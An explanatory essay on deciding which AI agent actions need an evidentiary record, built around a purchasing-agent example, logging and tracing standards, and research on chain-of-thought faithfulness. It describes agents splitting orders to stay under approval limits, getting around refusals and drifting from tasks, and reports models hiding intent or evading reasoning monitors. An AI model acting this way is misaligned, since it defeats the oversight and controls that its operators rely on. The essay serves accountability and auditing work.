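# Which AI agent actions need an evidentiary record

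## AI agents, logs and the question of what to record

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over several steps with limited human supervision. It does this by calling ordinary software tools, such as a search engine, a database, an email account or a company's ordering system. It can use them to change files, spend money, send messages and hand part of its work to another agent, and any of these actions can lead to a dispute. Whoever runs the agent then needs an evidentiary record, one complete and trustworthy enough for an outsider to establish what the agent did, under whose authority and under which rule. Such records cost money to make and keep, and nobody will ever ask about most of an agent's actions, so someone has to decide beforehand which actions need a record.

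The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI developer Anthropic of how people use agents, uses a definition that its researchers could apply to data. It defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code, calling outside services or messaging other agents. An observer can count these tools, and most problems with agents start with their use of tools.

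### The agent loop

An agent works by repeating a short cycle. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this cycle for Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent that runs on the user's own computer. The program combines the user's request and its standing instructions into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the language model. The model returns either a final answer for the user or a tool call, a structured request to have other software do something, such as list the files in a folder. For a tool call, the program carries out the request, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The model can then use the result to change its plan and request another tool. The cycle ends when the model returns a final answer.

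That closing message is often the least informative part of the run. Bolin's example is a single line telling the user that the agent has added a file, while the real output is the code it wrote or edited on the machine. A person who reads only the closing message has to trust the agent about the rest.

The prompt is a poor record of an agent's actions, even though every tool call and result goes into it. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so once the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, including an encrypted one that the user cannot read. This list works well enough for continuing the task, but anyone who later wants to know what a particular tool call returned will need a copy from somewhere else.

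### Logs, traces and policy gates

People usually look for evidence of what an agent did in a log, an automatic, time-ordered record of events in a system. Scarfone and Souppaya (2023), in *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, define an event as "an observable occurrence in a computing asset", and each log entry holds information about one event. Administrators use logs to tune performance, see what users did and investigate attacks. For an agent's tool call, an entry might give the time, the name of the tool and a code for success. The definition does not require anyone to keep the contents of the call, name the person on whose behalf the agent made it, or protect the entry against later changes. Scarfone and Souppaya also leave open what an organisation should log, a question that predates AI agents. They deliberately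 give no recommendations on the details, because needs vary so much, and they ask reviewers whether the guide should help organisations work out which categories of logging serve a purpose.

A trace is a set of log entries that preserves the connections between them. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for monitoring software, builds traces out of spans. According to OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, a span describes one unit of work, with a start time, an end time and whatever details the programmer attaches. It also carries an identifier for the whole trace and, unless it is the first, the identifier of its parent span. Monitoring software can use these identifiers to rebuild a tree, with the original request at the top and the operations it set off below, even when the operations ran in different data centres. An agent's task fits this form easily, with the task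 as the top span and the tool calls below it. Work that starts later and separately may form its own trace, which is linked to the first only if a programmer adds the link. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds common names for agents' spans, so that tools from different makers can read one another's traces.

Logs and traces describe what has happened or is happening, while a policy gate acts before an action is carried out. The gate is software between the agent and its tools that checks each requested action against written rules and allows it, refuses it or sends it to a person. A typical rule allows orders only to suppliers on an approved list. Because requests pass through the gate, it is also a convenient place to record them, including those it refuses. But a gate covers only the tools that someone has put behind it. Codex's sandbox, a related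 protection that restricts the files and network a command can reach, has the same limit. Bolin explains that it applies to the agent's built-in command-line tool, while tools from other servers have to enforce their own restrictions.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

A company can have all of this in place and still be unable to answer a complaint. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. The company wants to know what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible.

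Nian and colleagues distinguish between accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and can assign responsibility for violations. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. Auditing is the process of reconstructing the system's behaviour from that evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility.

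The difference is partly one of timing. Auditing in the email case begins after the complaint, and by then the system is either auditable or not, because an investigator cannot add details that nobody recorded. Nian and colleagues imagine a log that shows only the customer query and the final email. It omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, and that a person approved a reworded version. An auditor with only those two entries cannot tell whether the agent did its job properly or got around a refusal.

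Nian and colleagues conclude that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is nearly true by definition, since they define accountability by what an auditor can determine. It is less obvious in a broader sense of the word, because a law could make a company pay for whatever its agent does, with or without records. But without records, the company could not find out whether the cause was a bad decision by the model, a wrong instruction from an employee or false data from a tool, nor could it show that a complaint was unfounded.

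### Few steps matter, and nobody knows which

Keeping full evidence of everything is the simplest way to make sure it exists before a dispute does, but people hesitate because agents take so many steps. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) studies 2,518 agent runs, counting a thought, an action and the result that comes back as one step. The runs average 28 steps on SWE-bench (software repair), 33 on TerminalBench (command-line tasks) and 10 on BixBench (biological data analysis), and the longest reach 200. Bolin mentions that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control to the user. A company that gives its agents a hundred tasks a day, at thirty steps each, would accumulate 3,000 steps a day and more than a million a year.

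Most agent actions appear to be harmless. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and found that only 0.8%, or about one in 125, appeared irreversible. A typical example was sending an email to a customer. The figure is uncertain because Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls, the traffic comes from a single provider in late 2025 and early 2026, nearly half of it is software engineering, and some of the actions may have been simulations. It also leaves out reversible actions, many of which people dispute. Still, even if the true share of actions that matter were ten times as high, more than nine in ten would be inconsequential.

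People do not watch every step an agent takes as it happens. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. One explanation it offers is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. In long runs, a record would have to take the place of a witness's account.

Recording only the steps that seem important is unreliable, because a step's importance may not be apparent at the time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a close reading of 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, or at about the sixth step of 33. Of the 95 runs, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection in which people have marked the step they consider decisive for the failure. In 37 of those 88, the fault entered before the marked step. In 72% of all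 the failed runs, there was evidence against the error before the failure, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it.

Even after an agent has failed, it is hard to identify the step that caused the failure. *DeFA* (2026) presents a method that uses language models to do this. The method identifies the exact step in 52.7% of the Who&When runs, compared with 43.5% for the best competing method. In the longest runs, which have 33 to 130 steps, its success rate falls to 17.2%, though it still outperforms the other methods.

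These studies examined failed tasks rather than contested payments or leaked data, so their findings apply only in part. A bank transfer is an obvious action that may come up in a dispute, but it is hard to guess which of the thirty steps before the transfer will explain it.

Engineers who build strict controls for agents face the same question but have mostly left it to others. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) proposes that an agent should plan freely but have no power of its own to carry out certain high-risk actions. To put new software into service, for example, it would first have to collect signed statements from independent sources that the tests passed, that reviewers approved the code and that a security scan found nothing serious. The design is detailed, down to the expiry time on each statement, but it leaves the organisation to judge which actions are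 high-risk before installing anything. Salfeld-Nebgen warns that collecting the statements may be disproportionate for routine operations. He concludes that the open problem is "which actions warrant this level of governance and what evidence should be required", and calls it a question of judgement and accountability more than a technical one.

Others do say which actions need a record, but their answers differ. Nian and colleagues want usable records of all "policy-relevant actions", including tool calls, outside requests, file operations, database queries, approvals and handoffs between agents. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, set out a minimum bundle of evidence, but only for actions that change the state of something outside the agent. Only the first proposal covers a database query that changes nothing. Agents spend much of their time looking things up, so the choice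 between the two greatly affects how much a company has to keep.

### A purchasing agent in ten steps

Koch and Wellbrock test their ideas on an agent that buys things for a company. The agent receives a purchase request, looks up approved suppliers, contract terms and the budget, checks whether the amount needs a person's approval, waits for that approval if so, issues the order and stores the evidence. In one failure they describe, an out-of-date supplier record leads the agent to send a normal-looking order to a supplier that is not approved. In another, the agent obtains approval but the record does not show who gave it, so nobody can prove the purchase was fine even if it was.

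The following case adapts theirs. The second agent, the amounts and the other details are inventions. The company allows orders only to approved suppliers, and a person must approve any order of $5,000 or more. The agent:

1. reads a purchase request from an employee;
2. plans how to fulfil it;
3. searches the catalogue;
4. reads a contract that contains confidential prices;
5. saves a note to its long-term memory, which later tasks can draw on;
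6. hands the price comparison to a second agent;
7. tries to open the ordering portal of an unapproved supplier and is refused;
8. drafts an order to an approved supplier;
9. issues that order, for $4,800;
10. issues a second order for $4,800 to the same supplier an hour later.

A real run would take more than ten steps, since a catalogue search can take several passes through the loop, but ten are enough to show the difficulty. At the end of the month, someone in the finance department notices that the company owes one supplier $9,600 and that no person approved any of it. The agent may have split one purchase in two to stay under the limit, it may have sent the order again because the first confirmation got lost, or two employees may have needed the same thing on the same day. The two order forms would look identical in all three cases.

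## Actions and internal operations

Everyone would record the two orders in the purchasing case. People disagree about the seven steps before them, in which the agent plans, looks things up, takes a note, brings in another agent, receives a refusal and writes a draft. Some of these steps are actions, which may need a record. Others are internal operations, which stay inside the agent's own computation and change nothing that others rely on. There are at least four plausible ways to distinguish actions from internal operations, and they classify only one of the seven steps the same way without qualification.

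### Four definitions

The narrowest definition of an action includes only steps with a side effect, meaning a change in the world or in a system outside the agent. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) is a survey that applies ideas from computer design to language models. Its "observability axiom" uses this definition: "Every side-effecting operation must produce a traceable, auditable event record." Lin, Pao and colleagues compare this requirement to the way a database logs every write.

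A wider definition counts every step that crosses the agent's boundary, including steps that only read. Lin and colleagues switch to it within the same axiom when they ask engineers to log everything that passes between the software running the agent and its tools and memory, including lookups. A likely reason is that logging everything at one checkpoint is easier than working out in advance which calls will change something.

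One could also define actions as the steps that use delegated authority, a permission the agent has only because someone granted it, such as the company's login to its contract database. The argument for this definition is that agents do harm when they act with more authority than their user gave them, a point Nian and colleagues take from other research.

The last definition counts the steps that a written policy mentions. Nian and colleagues call their unit "policy-relevant actions" and say explicitly that it is "not every latent model state". Despite the name, their list, which runs from tool calls to handoffs, is the same for every company, whatever its policies are. The table therefore gives their list its own column, next to one for the company's two rules (orders go only to approved suppliers, and a person must approve orders of $5,000 or more).

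| Step | Has a side effect | Crosses the boundary | Uses delegated authority | Falls under the company's two rules | Is on the list of Nian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Plans | no | no | no | no | no |
| 3. Searches the catalogue | no | yes | only if the catalogue needs a login | no | yes |
| 4. Reads the confidential contract | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 5. Saves a note to memory | only if memory lies outside the agent | only if memory lies outside the agent | no, if the memory is its own | no | yes, if the memory is a file or database |
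| 6. Hands work to a second agent | not until the second agent acts | yes | yes, if it passes on access | no | yes |
| 7. Tries an unapproved supplier's portal | no | yes | no, it had none to use | yes | yes |
| 8. Drafts an order | only if it saves the draft outside | only if it saves the draft outside | no | no | only if it saves the draft to a file |

The company's own rules give the worst result, because they would put only the refused attempt on record out of the seven steps, and nobody could find out later where the agreed price came from. The company could write more rules, but it would have to foresee its disputes. Nian and colleagues prove that if a detail needed to check a rule is missing from every record that could have supplied it, the verdict is neither "complied" nor "violated" but undecidable, however many other events the log contains. One of their sample rules forbids any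 outside network call after the agent has accessed a certain class of data, unless something has first removed the sensitive parts. A company that adopts this rule next year cannot apply it to this year's runs if it logged the network calls but not the data access.

### Reading, remembering and delegating

Step 4 leaves the contract database unchanged, but it adds the confidential prices to the text that the model works from, so the agent can now disclose them. They could appear in the note, in the handover to the second agent or in an email to a competing supplier. If that supplier then quotes a price just below the confidential one, the company will want to know whether the agent had seen the contract. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026), a design for the software layer on which agents run, calls for a record of which data influenced an action and how the company had classified them.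 Influence is harder to record than access, because a log can show that the contract was in the prompt but not that the model used it.

It is unclear which side of the boundary long-term memory belongs on. Lin and colleagues place it outside the agent, so that memory reads and writes pass through the same checkpoint as tool calls, although in ordinary speech an agent's memory is part of the agent, which would make step 5 an internal operation. Their choice seems better because an error in memory can affect later tasks. If the note wrongly states that the company has approved a certain supplier, a later task, perhaps for a different employee, would start from that note with no way to tell where it came from. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) warns that agents lack a mechanism for checking their beliefs before they act, so badly grounded reasoning can enter memory and spread. Nian and colleagues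 cite a related problem with agents that serve several people from one shared store, where material from one user can carry over to another even without an attacker.

*TRACE* (2026), a proposed format for recording agents' reasoning, prohibits an agent from committing anything to memory until there is a record that carries a verdict on it. A memory write can count as an action without a rule this strict. A note that outlasts the task is an action because others, including later runs of the same agent, rely on it, while a scratch note that disappears with the task is an internal operation.

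Although the handover in step 6 is only text passing from one model to another, it is an action in its own right, and its record should include what the first agent asked for and which permissions it passed on. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which agent A gives a task to agent B, which uses a third-party add-on that calls an outside service, which returns sensitive data. The log contains B's call but does not show that A started the task or that B chose the add-on while it was running. The delegation chain, the line of authority from the person who gave the task to the agent that acted, is therefore broken, and more detail about B's call cannot repair it. A policy gate may not record the full chain either. The one on which Nian and colleagues base their measurements captures the agent that made the call and its session, but not the full chain above it.

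### Refusals, retries and failures to act

The refused attempt in step 7 had no effect, so a log of effects will not contain it. *Faramesh* (2026), another design for a control layer between agents and their tools, argues more generally that decisions cannot be reconstructed from effects, because several different decisions can produce the same effect and a denied action produces none. This argument applies to software that logs completed effects, which is how *Faramesh* defines monitoring software. Ordinary tracing can record somewhat more, because a span can hold a failed call and its error code, but the code will rarely show which rule the gate applied.

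A refusal is worth recording because it can mean different things depending on the surrounding events. The agent may have followed an outdated catalogue entry to the wrong supplier, or it may have tried several ways to get around the supplier rule. Step 7 also shows a flaw in the definition of authority. An agent that exceeds its authority is not using authority it has, so the definition would have to cover both the authority an agent claims and the authority it holds.

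Retries raise the question of what counts as one action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes keeping one evidence record per decision, to which the parts of the system that enforce the decision add whether it took effect. Under this scheme, a refused attempt is a decision that did not take effect, and an order that the network transmitted twice is still one decision. This would only partly help the finance department with its $9,600 bill. If the ordering software resent the order by itself, there is one decision on record. If the agent noticed that no confirmation had come and called the tool again, there are two, just as if it had split the purchase on purpose. The second call is marked as a retry only if the program writes a reference to the first call at the time, and Nian and colleagues observe that current traces seldom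 represent retries as such.

A failure to act is harder still, because there is no event to record. If the employee had asked the agent to cancel the first order and it never did, there would be no step for any of the four definitions to sort. Nian and colleagues find the same difficulty with approvals. If a record contains no approval, either nobody approved the action or nobody recorded the approval. They suggest the system could mark when each phase of a task begins and ends, but they regard the problem as open.

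A partial solution is to record duties. When the agent accepts the request to cancel, the system opens an entry, and an entry that stays open is evidence of the omission. *TRACE* contains a version of this, since it requires a record whenever an obligation changes status. The gate could similarly record, for each $4,800 order, that it compared the amount with the limit and that no approval was necessary. The finance department could then tell whether a check found nothing or never took place.

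The remaining hard case is the sandbox, an isolated environment meant to let an agent run commands without affecting anything outside it. Suppose the agent tests a script there, and the script contacts a supplier's server because someone left a network connection open. Under the side-effect definition, the command needed no record as long as everyone believed the sandbox was isolated, so the company could lack a record in exactly the case where it needs one. A definition based on the boundary avoids this problem if the boundary is drawn around the model's own computation rather than around the sandbox. The command then needs a record because it is a request to other software, wherever that software runs.

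These cases support the boundary definition, with some additions. An action is a step in which the agent sends something beyond the model's own computation, whether to a tool, another agent or a person, or stores something that outlasts the task. It is still an action if the gate refuses it or the tool fails. Everything else the agent does is an internal operation. Steps 3 to 7 are therefore actions. Planning and drafting are internal operations, but saving the draft is an action. The definition is deliberately broad and most of what it covers is trivial, so the amount of evidence kept for an action should depend on its significance.

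### The argument from human institutions

This line leaves the agent's deliberation off the record, and it is not obvious that it should. Salfeld-Nebgen offers the best reason for leaving it there, which he draws from the way institutions treat people. Spelled out in full, the argument runs:

1. Institutions have governed powerful people, such as physicians, judges and financial officers, through requirements at the point of action and not by monitoring their deliberation.
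2. AI agents resemble these people in the respects that make this work.
3. So institutions can govern agents at the point of action too.
4. What an institution does not need to govern, it does not need to record.
5. So only the act needs evidence.

Salfeld-Nebgen argues for the first three lines. He does not state the other two, although the log he proposes fits them because it records the decision, the evidence behind it and the rule applied, but no reasoning. His main example is a prescription for a controlled drug, which requires a verified patient record, a check for interactions with other drugs and a valid registration with the US drug authorities, each from a separate source. Reading the physician's mind, or the agent's reasoning, would not establish whether a licence is valid or a test has passed, because these are facts about the world. This part of the argument holds up well, since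 many disputes depend on the facts at the moment of action.

Some institutions require people to record their reasons as well as their actions. Judges usually have to give written reasons, and a higher court can overturn a judgment because those reasons are bad. Physicians write down their findings and the grounds for a treatment. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) cites the organisation theorists March and Olsen to argue that a decision's legitimacy also depends on how, under what authority and on what basis someone made it. The paper argues that a trail put together from logs is evidence of the system's behaviour, not of its reasoning.

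Institutions ask people to give an account of their reasons along with the act, and can hold them to it, but they don't ask for a transcript of the deliberation. A judge's notes and conversations with colleagues, for example, generally stay private. If the analogy supports anything, it supports recording a short statement of reasons with each important action. This is more than Salfeld-Nebgen's log contains, but much less than everything the model wrote along the way.

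The second premise has a bigger problem. If a purchasing manager sends two orders an hour apart, her employer can ask her why. A colleague can contradict her explanation, and she can lose her job for lying. An agent's model retains nothing from the run except what the software saved. If someone asks it the same question a month later, it will generate an explanation from the saved text, or from very little, and the explanation may sound equally convincing either way. Institutions could leave deliberation unrecorded partly because they could ask about it afterwards. With an agent, they have to collect during the run whatever they will want to know later, which undermines the fourth premise.

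Intent can also matter to fault. Splitting a purchase to stay below the approval limit is an evasion, while resending an order after a lost confirmation is a mistake. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that his model does not detect this difference. It checks that the conditions for a declared action hold, but an agent can split a harmful goal into steps that are each legitimate, just as a physician can write a formally correct prescription for an illegitimate purpose. Steps 9 and 10 fit this description because each order obeys the rules by itself. He suggests having a person review unusual patterns.

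A language model may have no intent in the sense that matters to a court, in which case fault would fall on a person or a company. The company would still have to find out what went wrong, and it can often do so from the inputs to the run. If the employee asked the agent to keep each order below $5,000, a record of step 1 is enough to explain the orders without the agent's reasoning. The reasoning becomes important when the inputs and actions fit more than one explanation.

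The opposing position is that developers should also log the agent's reasoning, including how it divided up its goal, which plans it rejected and how the information it looked up influenced its decisions. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (2026), a manifesto for building software services around agents, also calls for traces that run from the user's goal through planning steps and decision points to the final action. Suppose that in step 2 of the purchasing case, the agent considered a single order for $9,600 and rejected it because it would have needed approval. That fact would almost settle the dispute, but no record of actions would contain it.

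Some papers take positions in between. *TRACE* records reasoning in a fixed format when the agent makes a commitment, such as adopting a plan, but does not claim to measure the reasoning's quality. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* calls for records that explain why the agent acted and whether it was allowed to, but says that fully replaying a model's reasoning may be impractical because the same input can produce different outputs. It instead proposes reconstructing the information the agent had and rerunning the policy check, which gives the same result every time.

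### What written reasoning proves

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer or call a tool. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and it is what people usually mean when they propose to log an agent's reasoning. Its value as evidence depends on whether it reflects what led to the action.

A model's written reasoning is often informative. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that models that cheated on programming tasks often said outright that they intended to. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring monitorability*, found that monitors that see everything generally do best. The reasoning also helps investigators after an incident. Researchers at Redwood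 Research, an AI safety organisation, examined an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, said that a lack of reasoning transcripts would have greatly hindered the investigation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026).

A monitor, however, only has to raise a suspicion for someone to investigate. Evidence in a dispute has to withstand a challenge from the party it disfavours, and the research is less encouraging about that use. Researchers often test models by slipping a hint into a question and checking whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that models mentioned the hints they used in fewer than 20% of cases, according to the summary in *Mind the GAP* (2026). *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026)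 cites a test of 12 openly available models in which the share of faithful reasoning ranged from about 40% to 90%, and training method predicted the result better than model size. *Lie to Me* (2026) adds that faithfulness also depends on the task and on how the reasoning is built up. A company therefore cannot look up one figure for its model and apply it to purchasing.

An agent's written reasoning can also have little effect on its answer. *Project Ariadne* (2026) forced an agent to begin its reasoning from the false premise that humans do not cause climate change, and the agent gave almost the same answer as before. The user still got the right answer, but an auditor could not use the written steps to explain it, because they evidently did not produce it. This is a single case, and it may be especially likely with questions that have well-known answers, whereas an order to a supplier depends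 more on what the agent has just read.

*Mind the GAP* tracks cases in which an agent's reasoning mentions a risk but the agent makes the forbidden tool call anyway. Such a passage is useful to an investigator, who can compare it with the call. Its absence proves little, because models often omit what influenced them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that people increasingly use reasoning traces as audit logs, and warns that these audits are unsound if the traces do not reflect the computation. An attacker can exploit this reliance on traces by steering an agent to a chosen conclusion through reasoning that looks coherent.

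The newest models may worsen the problem. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's and that the model was less likely to write down anything incriminating. These findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade monitoring, and in its other tests the model broke security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI still called for ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought. Inc. Russia describes a later OpenAI study which found that newer models increasingly solve hard tasks without writing out the steps in detail, partly because developers want to reduce computing costs. If that continues, there will be less written reasoning to keep.

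A company that rents its model may not get the original text of its reasoning. In 2025 OpenAI advised leaving the raw reasoning unrestricted for monitoring and having a separate model summarise or clean up anything shown to users. The company can then store only one model's summary of another model's account. Using stored reasoning to correct the model is also risky. The same publication reports that when OpenAI penalised bad intentions in the reasoning, much of the misbehaviour continued and the model hid its intent. Reasoning is therefore better evidence if nobody trains the model to make it look good.

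When the agent's reasoning text is available and the action is important, the text should still be kept with the record of the action, as a claim for others to check, though keeping it has privacy drawbacks. Suppose the agent wrote before step 10 that no confirmation of the first order had arrived. If the ordering system's reply to step 9 contains a confirmation, the stated reason was false, and the company can find that out only if it kept the reply.

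## What makes an action significant

Few companies would want as much evidence of an agent searching a catalogue as of one ordering $4,800 of goods. A company therefore needs a test for which actions are significant, meaning that they must leave an evidentiary record. Lawyers and engineers have proposed several criteria, mostly for deciding when an agent should stop and ask a person. A company can use the same criteria to decide what to record, and it can count more actions as significant for that purpose, because making a record does not interrupt anyone.

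### Seven criteria

Salfeld-Nebgen reserves his controls for actions with irreversible side effects. The law firm Wiley's guide, *Managing Agentic AI in Real‑World Use*, lists actions that have consequences for consumers, put substantial money at risk, use sensitive data or are difficult to reverse. The firm also advises companies to define the limits of each agent's authority and to log enough detail to notice anomalies. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, call for checks before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, and when an action affects people other than the one who delegated it. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, base their sample rules on factors such as the sensitivity of the data an agent has touched, the agent's risk class and whether an action sends something outside the company.

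These proposals give six criteria. A seventh, whether an outside party relies on the result, is close to Shi and DiFranzo's concern for other people. Each of the seven works well in some cases and misleads in others.

| Criterion | Clear case | Case where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Sending a contract offer to a customer | Adding a supplier to the approved list and removing it after one order |
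| Size of the loss | An order for $400,000 | A $40 order from a supplier under sanctions |
| Effect on a person's rights | Rejecting a job application | Ranking 200 applications, of which a manager reads ten |
| Sensitivity of the data | Opening a patient's medical file | Combining names from one file with purchases from another, neither of them confidential |
| Breadth of the authority used | Changing other users' permissions with an administrator's login | Leaking data with nothing more than permission to read one database and send email |
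| Departure from the normal pattern | A purchasing agent opens the payroll database | Orders that grow slightly every month until they have doubled |
| Reliance by an outside party | A supplier starts production because of an order | A wrong price comparison that never leaves the company but decides who gets the order |

Reversibility is popular with engineers because they can often judge it from the tool alone. Nobody can recall a sent email, for example. But reversibility changes with time, as when a supplier accepts cancellations only until the goods ship. *SARC* (2026), a design for building rules into agent software, therefore takes account of how long each action remains reversible when it queues actions for human attention. Reversibility can also mislead about which actions need a record. After the agent restores the supplier list, the list looks as it always did, and only a record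 from the time would explain why the order went through. An automatic thank-you email is irreversible but trivial.

The rights criterion tends to miss steps that shape a decision without formally making it. California's privacy regulations, as Wiley summarises them, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions about consumers. In the ranking example, the manager formally made the decision, but the agent's ranking determined the outcome for the 190 applicants she never read about.

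An agent's authority can make its actions seem less or more significant than they are. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an agent with ordinary permissions to read a database and send email can already leak data. Meanwhile, if an agent ran under an administrator's account all day, every lookup would seem significant. Departures from the normal pattern are also an unreliable test. Kaptein and colleagues cite research on groups of agents whose behaviour shifted gradually, with each change within tolerance, so the test could miss such a shift. It could also flag the first order from a legitimate new supplier, which is unusual but harmless.

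A cautious company could call an action significant if any one of the seven criteria applies. That would catch more cases, but most of the misleading cases in the table are misleading because of something that happened before or after the action, so a test applied to one action at a time would still miss many of them.

### The same action in different circumstances

A company can't identify its agent's significant actions by going through the tools once and marking some of them, because the same action can be harmless or risky depending on the data involved and where it goes. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a marketing agent drafts a promotional email from sales figures and customer data, then syncs the draft to a marketing platform, a routine step in such work. The sync is risky if the draft has picked up internal pricing information, such as cost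 prices or profit margins, and an outside company runs the platform. It would be harmless if the draft contained only approved public content or went to an authorised internal destination.

Their benchmark, a standard set of test cases, contains 100 pairs built in this way. Cong and colleagues started from a workflow that complied with company policy and edited its earlier steps until one fact broke the policy, while leaving the final action the same. They used four kinds of fact, with 25 pairs for each:

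- ordinary information becomes sensitive in combination, as when a form for a business partner brings together customers' identities and their purchases;
- a message goes to the wrong recipient;
- a necessary approval is missing;
- the agent has drifted from its task, for instance by changing a different shop setting from the one the user asked for.

They left out cases in which a single earlier step gave the violation away.

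A language model then judged the final actions. When it saw only the action and its visible content, it flagged 9 of the 100 violations. It flagged 96 when it also received the user's request, the earlier steps and background information such as approval records and sensitivity labels, and had to work out the situation before judging. It also cleared 94% of the harmless twins. Four other models gave similar results, flagging 7% to 13% of the violations from the action alone and 88% to 97% with the reconstructed situation.

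Access to the history was not enough by itself. A rule-based check that read the earlier steps without inferring what they implied failed to prevent 92% of these violations. GuardAgent, the best protective system in the comparison, uses one agent to check another and failed to prevent 39%.

The 9% figure is partly a product of the design, as Cong and colleagues acknowledge, because they chose cases in which the final action looked innocent. It therefore doesn't measure how common such cases are. Their four-week audit of a real marketing agent provides some evidence on that. Outcomes violated policy in only 8% of cases, but the measure of unresolved risk, which takes the earlier steps into account, was 61%. A language model made the judgements in that audit too, although a replay in a sandbox had to confirm each violation. Cong and colleagues found few such cases in other benchmarks, counting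 30 in a set of 3,057 risky items and one in a set of 27. Such cases may seldom occur, or the makers of those benchmarks may not have been looking for them.

The paired design supports the firmer conclusion that significance cannot be a fixed property of a type of action, whatever the exact percentages. Both runs in a pair end with the same action, so a test that looks only at that action must classify both the same way and will be wrong about one of them. The model also needed information about the earlier steps to succeed, and an investigator with a record of the sync alone would be no better off than the model that saw only the final action.

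### Orders that add up

The orders in steps 9 and 10 of the purchasing case are for $4,800 each. Each is below the $5,000 limit, but together they total $9,600. US banking law has long dealt with the same problem, because banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government, which gives anyone with something to hide a reason to make several smaller deposits.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), several cash transactions count as one if the bank knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and total more than $10,000 in a business day. The current text, eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, also treats all of a bank's domestic branches as one institution.

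Structuring is a criminal offence under the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, which applies to people who act "for the purpose of evading" a required report on cash transactions. According to FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of a manual for US bank examiners, this can be an offence even if the deposits never exceed $10,000 at any one bank on any one day. But the manual also tells examiners not to assume that a customer who deposits $9,900 in cash on Monday and another $9,900 on Wednesday is structuring. They may first have to look into the nature of the transactions and the history of the account.

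The purchasing company would benefit most from a rule for adding orders together. If all orders to one supplier on one day counted as a single order, step 10 would have needed a person's approval, whether the agent was splitting a purchase, repeating an order after a lost confirmation or serving two employees. The company would not have to show the agent's purpose, which is the hard part of proving structuring. But it would need a record of the supplier, amount and time of step 9, even though that order was below the limit and looked insignificant when the agent placed it.

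People can easily get around a daily total by waiting until the next day, or a total for each agent by using two agents. FinCEN, the US Treasury's bureau for financial crime, was once asked about a customer who sent cash to the same recipient on the same day through two agents of one money-transfer business. The agents, which were people or shops rather than software, didn't know of each other's transactions, but the business knew of both. FinCEN replied by citing the rule for adding transactions together, which depends on what the financial institution knows. By analogy, a company with ten purchasing agents has to keep a total across all of them.

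Even a simple threshold like $10,000 depends on circumstances. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* describes an order, in force from September 2026 to March 2027, that lowers the threshold to $1,000 for currency exchanges, cheque cashers and similar businesses in certain ZIP codes near the Mexican border. A $3,000 cash exchange is reportable there but generally not elsewhere. The Treasury is also considering higher thresholds that take into account how long a bank has known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

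### Rules over a whole sequence

Kaptein and colleagues propose a general form for rules of this kind. They call the series of steps an agent takes on a task its path, and they write each rule as a function:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent's identity, including its purpose and risk class. P is the path so far, with the input and output of each step, and s* is the proposed next action. Σ is a shared state with relevant facts about other agents, such as which data they have read. The function returns the probability that the action would break the rule. Ordinary access permissions are a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. The function has to be deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same result, so that an auditor can repeat the calculation later.

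One of their sample rules applies to the marketing email. If the next action sends data outside the company, the score is the highest sensitivity level the agent has accessed divided by the top of the scale. Otherwise it is 0. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 5 and internal prices are at level 4. The same sync of the draft to an outside platform then scores 0.8 if the agent has read the prices and 0 if it has read only public material.

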